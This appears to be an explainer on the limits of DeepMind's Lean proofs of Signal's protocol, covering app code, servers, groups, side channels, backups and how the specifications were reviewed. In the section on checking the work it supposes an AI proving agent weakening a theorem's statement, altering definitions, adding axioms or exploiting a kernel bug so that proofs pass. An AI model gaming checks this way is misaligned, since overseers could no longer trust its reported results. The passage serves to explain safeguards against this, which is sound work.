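Chaudhuri and colleagues leave group chats, sealed sender and server-side protocols for later work, and put side channels and other secrets in memory out of scope, according to *Signal 協定一對一對話的機器檢查證明與美國大陪審團傳票* (2026), the Chinese version of anoni.net's article. VPNLab.io also reports that the researchers did not verify the mobile apps directly. The news coverage doesn't mention keyboards, message databases or backups among the paper's exclusions, but these are also outside the proofs because a harness for setting up sessions and exchanging messages doesn't need them.

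### From the keyboard to libsignal

A phone's keyboard is a separate program that handles every letter before Signal does. Many keyboards learn from what people type, and some send data to their makers. Signal's Android app has an "incognito keyboard" setting that requests that the keyboard not learn from messages, but Signal cannot enforce this.

The app then decides which session to use and gives the text to libsignal. A mistake at this point can send a correctly encrypted message to the wrong person. Until Signal fixed it in July 2021, a rare bug in the Android app added pictures from other conversations to the ones people meant to send. libsignal encrypted the extra pictures properly for whoever received them. A theorem about confidentiality would still have held, because confidentiality here means that only the recipient the app chose can read the message.

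### Sealed sender

Bob's phone needs to know that the message comes from Alice, so that it can use the right session. If her name were on the outside, the server could record who writes to whom. Signal therefore puts the name inside a second layer of encryption. In simplified form:

```
inner = "meet at six", encrypted by the Triple Ratchet
outer = Alice's certificate and inner, encrypted for Bob's identity key

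The server sees: "for Bob", outer
```

The certificate is a statement, signed by Signal's server, that a certain identity key belongs to Alice's account. It expires after a short time. Bob's phone decrypts the outer layer, checks the certificate and passes the inner part to the ratchet.

A bug that exposed the certificate would reveal to the server that Alice writes to Bob, but the server still could not read the text. The damage could be worse if Bob's app did not check the server's signature on the certificate, because Mallory could then make a certificate that links Alice's name to Mallory's own identity key and start a session with Bob. The authentication theorem would still hold, because the message would come from the owner of that key. Bob's main protection would be a notice that Alice's safety number had changed.

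Sealed sender has a weakness even without bugs. When Bob's phone receives a message from Alice, it normally sends her a delivery receipt, so the server delivers something to Bob and, moments later, something to Alice. One such pair of deliveries is weak evidence that they are talking, since millions of people use Signal at once, but the pattern repeats as they keep messaging. Martiny and colleagues showed in 2021, using theory and simulations, that Signal could link two people in this way after as few as five messages.

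### The server's own protocols

The attacker in DeepMind's model controls the servers, so a fault in Signal's server software cannot by itself reveal the text of a message that the theorems cover. But the servers also run protocols that protect information other than message text.

Alice's phone finds out which of her contacts use Signal by sending their numbers to a secure enclave, a sealed part of the server's processor designed so that even the server's operator can't inspect it. A flaw there could reveal her address book. Enclaves also protect the PIN that Alice uses to recover her contacts and settings on a new phone. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, so its security depends on the enclave blocking further guesses after a few wrong ones. If that limit failed, someone with access to the server could try every possible PIN.

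Registration relies on a code that Signal sends to a phone number. In 2022, attackers broke into Twilio, the company that delivered those codes, and could have registered about 1,900 people's numbers on their own devices without attacking the encryption.

The server also hands out one-time prekeys. *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026) notes that a first message has no forward secrecy without one. Strangers may be able to use up a Signal user's prekeys. Gegenhuber and colleagues showed in 2025 that anyone could do this to a WhatsApp user by requesting keys repeatedly. A limit on requests would prevent this, but that limit is part of the server's software.

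In October 2026, US prosecutors subpoenaed Signal for all account information on four phone numbers. Signal replied that three had no account and, for the fourth, gave the date and time the account was created and the date it last connected, anoni.net reports. This is good evidence of how little Signal keeps, but somebody who took over the servers could start to record more, including internet addresses and the time, size and recipient of every message.

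### Group chats

If Alice writes to a group of 20 people, her phone encrypts each message once instead of running a separate ratchet for each of the other 19 members. It first creates a chain key and a pair of signing keys, and sends the chain key and the public signing key to each member over their one-to-one sessions. It then encrypts and signs each message and moves the chain forward. The signature is necessary because every member has the chain key and could otherwise write messages in Alice's name.

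DeepMind's theorems are relevant to the first step, since the phones send the keys over one-to-one sessions, but they don't cover the steps after it. The group chain has no Diffie–Hellman exchanges, so someone who copies Alice's chain key can read everything she later sends to the group until her phone replaces the key, for example after a member leaves. Someone who copies Bob's phone gets every other member's chain key. Post-compromise security can therefore hold for Alice's chat with Bob but not for their group.

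A group also needs a reliable list of members, because each member's phone sends its keys to everyone on the list. Signal's servers store the list in encrypted form, and members use cryptographic credentials to prove that they may change it. If a bug let a stranger join, each member's phone would send the stranger its keys over a session that satisfied every theorem. In 2018, Rösler, Mainka and Schwenk reported a flaw of this kind in Signal. Anyone who knew a group's long random ID and one member's phone number could join, and a former member would have known both. Signal has since redesigned its groups.

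### Leftover secrets in memory

When Bob's phone decrypts "meet at six", the message key and the text are both in its memory. Deleting the key from the session doesn't necessarily erase every copy. A function might have copied the key to its working memory, where it stays until something overwrites it. Programmers can write zeros over a secret right after using it, but compilers often remove those instructions because no later part of the program reads the zeros.

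In a theorem about forward secrecy, the thief gets Bob's state as the specification defines it. If that definition includes only the stored session, the theorem can hold even though someone who copies the phone's whole memory could find an old message key. A proof about machine code could rule out such a leftover key, since it starts from the instructions left after compilation. But someone would have to state a theorem about what remains in memory, and DeepMind's team put other secrets in memory out of scope.

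### Stored messages and backups

Forward secrecy protects messages intercepted in transit once the phones have deleted their keys. But Bob's app keeps the text in an encrypted database until he deletes it or a timer runs out, and anyone who can open the database can read the text without the message keys. Until 2024, Signal's desktop app kept the database key in an ordinary text file on the same computer, where any program running under the user's account could read it.

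Sandvik (2026), in *About Signal, spyware in Morocco, and Halloween candy*, mentions PINs, disappearing messages, usernames and backups when describing Signal as more private than WhatsApp. All of these depend on code outside the proofs. When Alice sends a disappearing message, her phone includes a timer setting, and each app deletes its own copy when the time is up. The encryption can't make Bob's phone delete its copy, so the message would remain if a bug stopped the timer or if Bob installed a modified app that ignored it.

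Backups carry a greater risk because they collect many messages in one place. Signal introduced optional online backups in 2025. The phone encrypts them with a 64-character recovery key that Signal doesn't have. If a faulty app generated predictable recovery keys, an attacker with access to the backups could read years of messages, including some whose ratchet keys had been deleted long before.

### The screen

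To show a message, the app has to turn bytes from another person into text and images. In 2018, researchers found that Signal's desktop app treated some messages as web pages. An attacker could send a message containing code that the app would run, giving the attacker access to the victim's conversations. This could happen even if libsignal decrypted the message exactly as the specification required.

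The operating system also handles the text that Bob sees. Google and Apple have built AI assistants into their systems that read the screen, and whatever an assistant captures may end up in a database on the phone or on a remote server, outside Signal's control. *Signal 對作業系統 AI 助理的截圖封鎖與限制* (2026), another anoni.net article, describes the defences that Signal announced in November 2026:

| System | What Signal's app does | Gap |
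|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Blocks screenshots of Signal by default | The user can turn the setting off |
| Android | Blocks screenshots once it detects an assistant asking to read the screen | The app cannot detect assistants on some phones, and the user can turn the block off |
| Mac | Nothing, because Signal found no reliable way to block screenshots | The user has to exclude Signal in the settings for Siri, Apple's assistant |

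Signal calls the fix incomplete. For example, an assistant might also read files on the device. Alice's settings don't protect her if Bob uses a Mac or has switched off the protection, because his assistant can read her messages on his screen. Stronger theorems about libsignal would not prevent this, because the assistant reads the messages after they are decrypted.

### Side channels

A side channel is information that leaks through how a program runs instead of through what it outputs. Suppose Bob's phone checks the eight-byte tag on a message with this code, which is not from libsignal:

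```
for i = 0 to 7:
    if tag[i] != expected[i]:  return reject
return accept
```

The code gives the right answer for every tag, but it stops at the first wrong byte, so a tag with a correct first byte takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who can measure the difference can try up to 256 values for the first byte, keep the slowest, and move on to the second. Forging a tag this way takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses instead of up to 2^64. The attacker would have to repeat each guess many times over a real network, because random delays are much longer than the timing difference. libsignal avoids the problem by comparing all the bytes every time.

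The usual correctness theorem states that the code accepts a tag exactly when it equals the expected one. That is true of both the leaky version and the safe one. Time does not appear in the theorem, and a mathematical description of a processor usually contains registers and memory but no clock. To exclude this leak, researchers prove a different kind of theorem:

```
if    two runs differ only in their secret values,
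then  they execute the same instructions in the same order
 and  they access the same memory addresses
```

The published proofs don't show that the code takes the same path whatever its secrets are. That property compares two runs, so it doesn't follow from a theorem about the output of each run. It also has to be true of the machine code. In 2024, Antoon Purnal showed that the Clang compiler could turn carefully written code for Kyber, the method that became ML-KEM, into machine code that took different paths depending on a secret. He recovered a private key in less than ten minutes. DeepMind's approach would suit theorems about this property well, because it starts from compiled code.

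On some processors, even the same division instruction runs faster for some numbers than for others. Researchers used this difference in an attack called KyberSlash to recover private keys from several implementations of Kyber that divided a secret number by 3,329. Power use can also depend on the data, though an attacker usually needs equipment close to the device to measure it.

Side channels can reveal personal information as well as cryptographic keys. *Automated Side-Channel Analysis of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations* extracted a model of WhatsApp from its compiled code, added rules for what the processor leaks, and found an attack that could reveal a victim's contacts. In 2024, Gegenhuber and colleagues described a simpler leak in both WhatsApp and Signal. A stranger can send messages that make the victim's phone return delivery receipts without showing a notification. How quickly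 the receipts arrive can reveal whether the victim is using the phone.

The definition of secrecy allows encryption to reveal a message's length. In the secrecy game, the attacker must choose two texts of the same length, because a longer text generally produces a longer ciphertext. Signal's apps pad messages to hide small differences in length, but anyone watching the traffic can still tell a video from a short text.

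### What carries over to the phone apps

The researchers expect their results to carry over only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. Outsiders can check part of that condition because Signal publishes its source code and its Android app has a reproducible build, so they can compile the same source and compare the result with the app in the store. They can then see which version of libsignal the app contains and whether anyone has altered it.

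The phone apps come from different builds than the harness, even when the Rust code is the same. Many desktop computers use x86 processors, which don't run any of the verified instructions. The theorems are still good evidence that libsignal's logic is right on those machines, since most logic errors would have appeared in the harness too. But they can't rule out a compiler error that affects only another build.

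The apps also include a lot of code outside libsignal. Signal's developers write the apps in languages such as Kotlin, Swift and TypeScript, and a layer of "bridge" code converts data between those languages and libsignal's Rust. If the bridge passed the wrong session, libsignal would encrypt the message for the wrong person.

Code unrelated to encryption can also cause harm, because it often shares memory with libsignal. In 2023, attackers were exploiting a flaw in libwebp, a widely used library for displaying pictures, and Signal had to update its desktop app. A flaw like that can let a malicious picture overwrite memory or run the attacker's instructions. The verified code would then no longer run under the conditions described in the proof. The harness doesn't display pictures, so this kind of attack can't occur in it.

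### Monitoring the apps as they run

Said and Morio examined the apps people use. They recorded what Signal's desktop app and WhatsApp Web did while running, and used a program called SpecMon to compare the recordings with their formal models.

For Signal, they added annotations to the libraries that the app uses. WhatsApp's code isn't public, so they used the developer tools in the Chrome browser to intercept its calls to its own version of libsignal. Each event in a recording consists of a function's name, its inputs and its result. In simplified form, part of one might look like this:

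```
next_key(chain key 51…)           = message key 8f…
encrypt(8f…, "meet at six")       = c4…
send(c4…)
```

For each event, the monitor looks for a rule in the model that allows it. If the app sent the text itself instead of `c4…`, no rule would match and the monitor would report a violation. Sometimes several rules match, and the monitor keeps every possible explanation until a later event shows which is correct.

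Tamarin, the automated prover, also takes the same rules as input, with small changes to make the proof manageable. If Tamarin proves a property of the rules, and every event in a recording fits those rules, the property holds for that recording, within the limits of the symbolic model.

All the normal runs fitted the models. Tamarin proved authentication and the secrecy of the first root key for both Signal and WhatsApp. The WhatsApp model was the first formal model of WhatsApp Web's version of the protocol, and building it and running the experiments took one person three weeks. The Signal model includes sealed sender, which DeepMind left out, but the researchers used it only to check that the app followed the sealed sender rules. They did not prove that those rules hide the sender.

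Monitoring can reveal a wrong order of steps, a badly formatted message or a cryptographic function with the wrong input. It misses anything that doesn't appear as an event, including side channels, leaks from memory and how the app stores data. It also can't find a bug in code that didn't run during the test. The researchers have to trust their recording tools, and they assume that the app may be faulty but isn't malicious. A malicious app could send a secret through an unrecorded channel.

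### WhatsApp and Google Messages

DeepMind did not check any of WhatsApp's software, but some headlines wrongly applied its result to WhatsApp. 9to5Mac's headline was "Google DeepMind analysis proves Signal and WhatsApp encryption is secure", as cited by VPNLab.io. The Indian news site Andhrajyothy (2026) claimed in a Telugu headline that Google DeepMind had proved readers' WhatsApp chats safe.

WIRED more carefully described the work as "further independent validation of the cryptography" on platforms that include Signal, Google Messages and WhatsApp (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*). That description is reasonable for the design the apps share, because a theorem about an abstract protocol supports every app that follows the same rules.

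DeepMind's paper describes the protocols in WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and Google Messages as variants of Signal's, according to anoni.net. The undocumented differences that Said and Morio found in WhatsApp are in the Double Ratchet. They aren't necessarily weaknesses, but they could break the proof that links the program to the protocol, and somebody would have to redo that proof for WhatsApp's code. In principle they wouldn't need the source code, because DeepMind's method works on compiled programs, but writing a specification would be much harder without public documentation.

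VPNLab.io notes that DeepMind's announcement names Google Messages as an app that the protocol protects, but the harness contained Signal's code, not Google's. Google also said in 2023 that Messages would adopt Messaging Layer Security, a different encryption standard. Theorems about PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet don't apply to conversations that use that standard.

Albrecht, Dowling and Jones (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Multi-Device Group Messaging in WhatsApp*, combined WhatsApp's limited documentation with reverse engineering to work out how its groups operate when people use several devices. They wrote a formal description and proved on paper which guarantees it provides. Unlike DeepMind's machine-code theorems, their model treats each device as a separate participant and includes what happens when a user removes one.

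They also found that WhatsApp doesn't use cryptography to control who belongs to a group. Whoever controls the server can add a member, and the other members' phones will then encrypt new messages for that person too. The app shows a notice that someone has joined, but in a large group people may not read it.

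## How the specification and the proofs were checked

Lean's kernel checks the proofs for the code that the theorems cover, but people have to check the specifications, which is much easier to get wrong.

### Who did what

The DeepMind researchers used several AI models to turn Signal's security goals into Lean specifications. Human experts reviewed every specification, according to the announcement, which Schneier quotes. Agents running on Gemini Carbon, one of Google's Gemini 4 models, then wrote the proofs. anoni.net reports that five people completed the proof work in four weeks and that, according to the paper, its authors wrote none of the proofs by hand.

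In *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, Ganglani (2026) compares the work on Signal with that of AlphaProof, the earlier DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad organisers supply the problems, but for Signal somebody first had to write the problem, and any error in it would affect everything that followed.

An agent that can't prove a hard theorem might prove an easier one instead. For example, it could add a few words to the statement:

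```
approved:  in every run, the attacker doesn't learn the key, except in the listed cases
altered:   in every run of at most two messages, the attacker doesn't learn the key,
           except in the listed cases
```

If an agent altered the statement of a theorem, the kernel would accept a valid proof of the altered version, because it doesn't compare the statement with the one the researchers wanted. An agent could also change a definition that the theorem uses, or add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. To prevent this, Chaudhuri and colleagues accept a proof only if the kernel checks it against the approved specification. Axiom, a company that builds AI provers, took a similar precaution when its agent proved that circuits for two hash functions were correct. After the kernel had checked the proofs, a second program compared the theorems with the reference statements to make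 sure they were unchanged.

### Why nobody has to read 6.5 million lines

The paper puts the proofs at about 6.5 million lines. One reader of Schneier's blog asked who was going to read it all, given that a paperback has about 10,000 lines, which would make the proofs as long as 650 paperbacks. Kohli and Chaudhuri's post gives two different sizes, "over three million lines" in the page's description and over six million in its text. The news reports don't explain the difference.

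The kernel checks the proofs however long they are, so readers need to judge only the trusted part:

| Part | Approximate lines | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications and definitions | 18,000 | People |
| Description of how machine code behaves | 8,000 | People |
| Proofs | 6.5 million | Lean's kernel |

The first two rows make up 0.4 percent of the total. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read them in 130 hours, a little over three working weeks, while the proofs would take about 16 years. But mistakes in these lines do the most damage, and reviewing them requires knowledge of cryptography, ARM processors and Lean. Few people know all three well, so a thorough review probably needs a team.

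The kernel is itself a program and could have a bug that lets a false theorem through. That matters more when AI agents write the proofs, because an agent that tries millions of steps might use such a bug without anyone noticing. Checking a proof with a second, independent kernel reduces this risk, because a false theorem would have to get past both. Lean FRO lists several independent kernels, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. Anyone can build another and submit it to a public website. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug. The news coverage mentions a check by Lean's kernel but doesn't say whether anyone has run the Signal proofs through a second one.

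### How a wrong specification can pass

The errors that remain at the end of a project are more likely to make the theorems too weak than too strong. If a specification is too strict, the agents can't prove it and somebody has to find out why, but nothing draws attention to a missing requirement because the proof still succeeds.

Correcting a specification that is too strong can make it too weak. Suppose a researcher writes that authentication holds no matter which single key is stolen. The agents find that this is false, because a thief with Bob's signed prekey can pose as Alice to him. The researcher should add an exception for the theft of that key. If they instead add an exception for the theft of any key, the agents can prove the theorem, but it no longer rules out a thief using Alice's identity key to pose as Bob to her.

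In the worst case, a theorem's assumptions contradict each other. Suppose a definition puts two steps in the wrong order, so that in an honest run Bob's phone deletes his one-time prekey and then uses it to complete the handshake. No run can satisfy this definition, so a theorem that begins "in every honest run" has no runs in which it could fail. It is true of any program, even one that sends every message unencrypted. Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuous. Researchers can guard against this by also proving that at least one run meets all the assumptions, for instance one in which Alice and Bob complete a handshake and exchange a message.

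A definition can also let the attacker steal too little. If the specification's definition of theft included Bob's chain keys but not the stored keys for late messages, the forward secrecy theorem would hold even if a bug in libsignal kept every stored key forever.

If the description of the processor reversed the meaning of a common instruction, hardly anything in the program would work according to that description, and the agents would soon get stuck. A mistake about a rare case, such as how an instruction treats the largest possible number, might never block a proof. Researchers can look for such mistakes by running an instruction on a real chip with many inputs and comparing the results with the description. The news reports don't say how DeepMind tested its 8,000 lines.

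A specification can also leave out something users want. A program that never started a conversation would satisfy handshake secrecy, authentication, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, because it would never send anything for an attacker to read or accept anything forged. Similarly, a fault could make libsignal crash or lose messages without violating any of these properties. Ganglani is therefore right to object to the idea that DeepMind showed Signal has zero bugs.

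Ganglani also writes that a proof is worthless if the specification is wrong, which is true of a vacuous theorem but too harsh for most mistakes. For example, an authentication theorem with an exception it shouldn't have still rules out every attack that doesn't fall under an exception.

### Human review and the flagged one percent

People can review a specification better when they have something exact to compare it with. For SHA-2, one of its hash functions, Axiom had an official American standard that lists every constant and rotation, so its staff could compare the Lean version with the standard piece by piece. Signal publishes similarly exact instructions for its protocol, which help reviewers check the definitions of what the phones do. Signal's security goals are harder to compare. A reviewer who reads that later messages become secret again after a theft still has to decide which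 message is the first safe one, what the thief may do in the meantime, and whether the Lean definition matches.

The paper's nine authors include Jonathan Katz, who co-wrote a widely used cryptography textbook, and Tej Chajed, who has worked on verified file systems. Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code: KI beweist Signal-Verschlüsselung*, an article on the German site SmartHome Kompass, that Signal's staff gave feedback on the method. They may not have read the specifications. It is unclear from the news reports whether anyone outside Google reviewed the specifications line by line.

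After writing the proofs, the agents audited them and flagged about one percent of the codebase for a person to check again. VPNLab.io takes this to mean one percent of the proof, or roughly 65,000 lines. If that reading is correct, the flagged passages must include proof code, because the whole trusted part has fewer lines than that. Experts had already reviewed every specification, so the flagging was an additional check.

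An audit of this kind can reveal, for example, that a proof never uses one of its theorem's assumptions. The theorem may then be stronger than it looks, or its conclusion may be trivially true because of a badly chosen definition. An agent that has just worked through the proof can notice this more easily than a person, who would have to search millions of lines for it.

But the audit can't establish that the other 99 percent contains no mistakes in meaning. AI models also helped to write the specifications, and an auditing agent may make the same mistake as the model that wrote a faulty definition, and so fail to flag it. The reports don't include what the agents flagged, whether the researchers changed anything as a result, or how many deliberately planted mistakes the agents would catch. Without this information, the experts' review of all the specifications is better evidence than the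 one percent figure.

### Two old bugs put back

The researchers also tested whether their specifications could distinguish secure code from insecure code. They restored two real vulnerabilities that Signal had fixed long before, each in an isolated copy of the code, and compiled the copies. The agents then proved that both versions were insecure, and Lean checked the proofs. Each bug violated a symbolic theorem. The paper has a section on the bugs, but EconoTimes and the other news reports don't describe them or identify the properties they broke.

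Proving that a program is insecure is different from failing to prove that it is secure:

```
secure:    in every run outside the listed cases, the attacker doesn't learn the key
insecure:  in at least one run outside the listed cases, the attacker learns the key
```

If agents fail to prove that a program is secure, it may be insecure, or the agents may not have found the right argument. A proof that it is insecure settles the question. For a fault that breaks secrecy, the proof can describe one run, including the messages the attacker sends and the steps they take to work out the key, and show that the compiled program behaves that way. Schneier quotes WIRED's summary that the older versions "could not be formally verified", which is weaker than what the agents proved.

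The test is good evidence against vacuous theorems. If a theorem's assumptions contradicted each other, it would be true of every program, including the buggy ones, so nobody could prove that the bugs violated it. The test therefore rules out contradictory assumptions for the one or two symbolic theorems that the bugs broke, provided that the researchers used the same specification for the faulty versions as for the current one. It also shows that the link between machine code and protocol works in both directions, since a fault in the compiled program made a statement about Alice's and Bob's security false.

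Two bugs are too few to show how many others the specifications would catch. Specifications that miss half of all serious vulnerabilities would still catch both of two randomly chosen ones a quarter of the time. The researchers also knew about the bugs in advance and chose which ones to restore, so they may have picked bugs that their specifications obviously covered. Both bugs violated symbolic theorems, so they provide little evidence about whether the definitions in the computational theorems are right.

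A more demanding test would restore every past vulnerability in the parts of libsignal that the harness uses. Researchers could also create faults by deleting one check at a time from the program and asking the agents whether each theorem still holds. If a theorem still held after a deletion, somebody would have to find out whether the check was unnecessary or the specification had a gap. Said and Morio ran one such test of their monitor by removing the signature check from Signal's desktop app. Because the agents write proofs in days or weeks, hundreds of these tests may be feasible, although Google told WIRED that its method needs a lot of computing power, according to VPNLab.io.

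According to WIRED, DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of the current code it examined, though the code could still contain flaws that none of the theorems rule out.

### What outsiders can check

DeepMind has published the specifications, theorems and proofs on GitHub. Newzroom dot Africa notes that other teams can replay the proofs and compare the formal statements with the threats they worry about. The reports describe a release of the work's results and don't mention a release of the agents, so outsiders may need their own AI provers to extend the proofs.

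A full independent check would have four parts:

1. Compile libsignal 0.105.4, spqr and the harness with the same compiler, and confirm that the result matches the bytes that the theorems are about. Otherwise the proofs might describe a slightly different program.
2. Run all the proofs through Lean, and preferably through a second kernel.
3. List the axioms behind each theorem, which Lean can do with one command, and make sure that they include nothing except Lean's standard ones and the assumptions that the paper declares.
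4. Read the 26,000 trusted lines.

Computers do most of the work in the first three, and checking a proof takes far less computing power than finding one. A university group could probably complete them in days if the release includes everything needed to rebuild the file. The fourth takes weeks of expert time. A successful replay in Lean can't replace it, because Lean also accepts a valid proof of a weak theorem.

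anoni.net had found no reproduction by other researchers as of 14 November. That was only four days after the announcement, too soon for a careful reading of the specifications, so it doesn't count for or against the result.

Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, said that the work "gives us even greater confidence" in the code's privacy guarantees. Kret co-wrote the PQXDH specification and is well placed to judge whether a theorem about it makes sense. But DeepMind published the statement in its own announcement, and Kret doesn't claim in the part quoted by news sites that Signal checked the Lean files.

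The cryptographer Schneier wrote that the work "seems like a good thing" and otherwise mostly quoted WIRED and DeepMind. According to Ganglani, a discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, drew 182 comments in about 18 hours, and the sharpest were about the gap between what the proofs cover and what the publicity implied. Ganglani doesn't mention anyone finding an error in the specifications or the proofs.

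Signal Shot may eventually provide a different kind of check. The Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO announced the project at a workshop in Paris in April 2026 (Bhargavan 2026, *Software Verification in Lean*), more than six months before DeepMind published its proofs. Its researchers are writing their own definitions of the protocol and its attackers. Once both sets of definitions are complete, somebody could try to prove that DeepMind's theorem on handshake secrecy implies Signal Shot's, and vice versa. The place where a proof failed would point to a difference between the two groups' definitions, such as which keys the attacker may steal and when.
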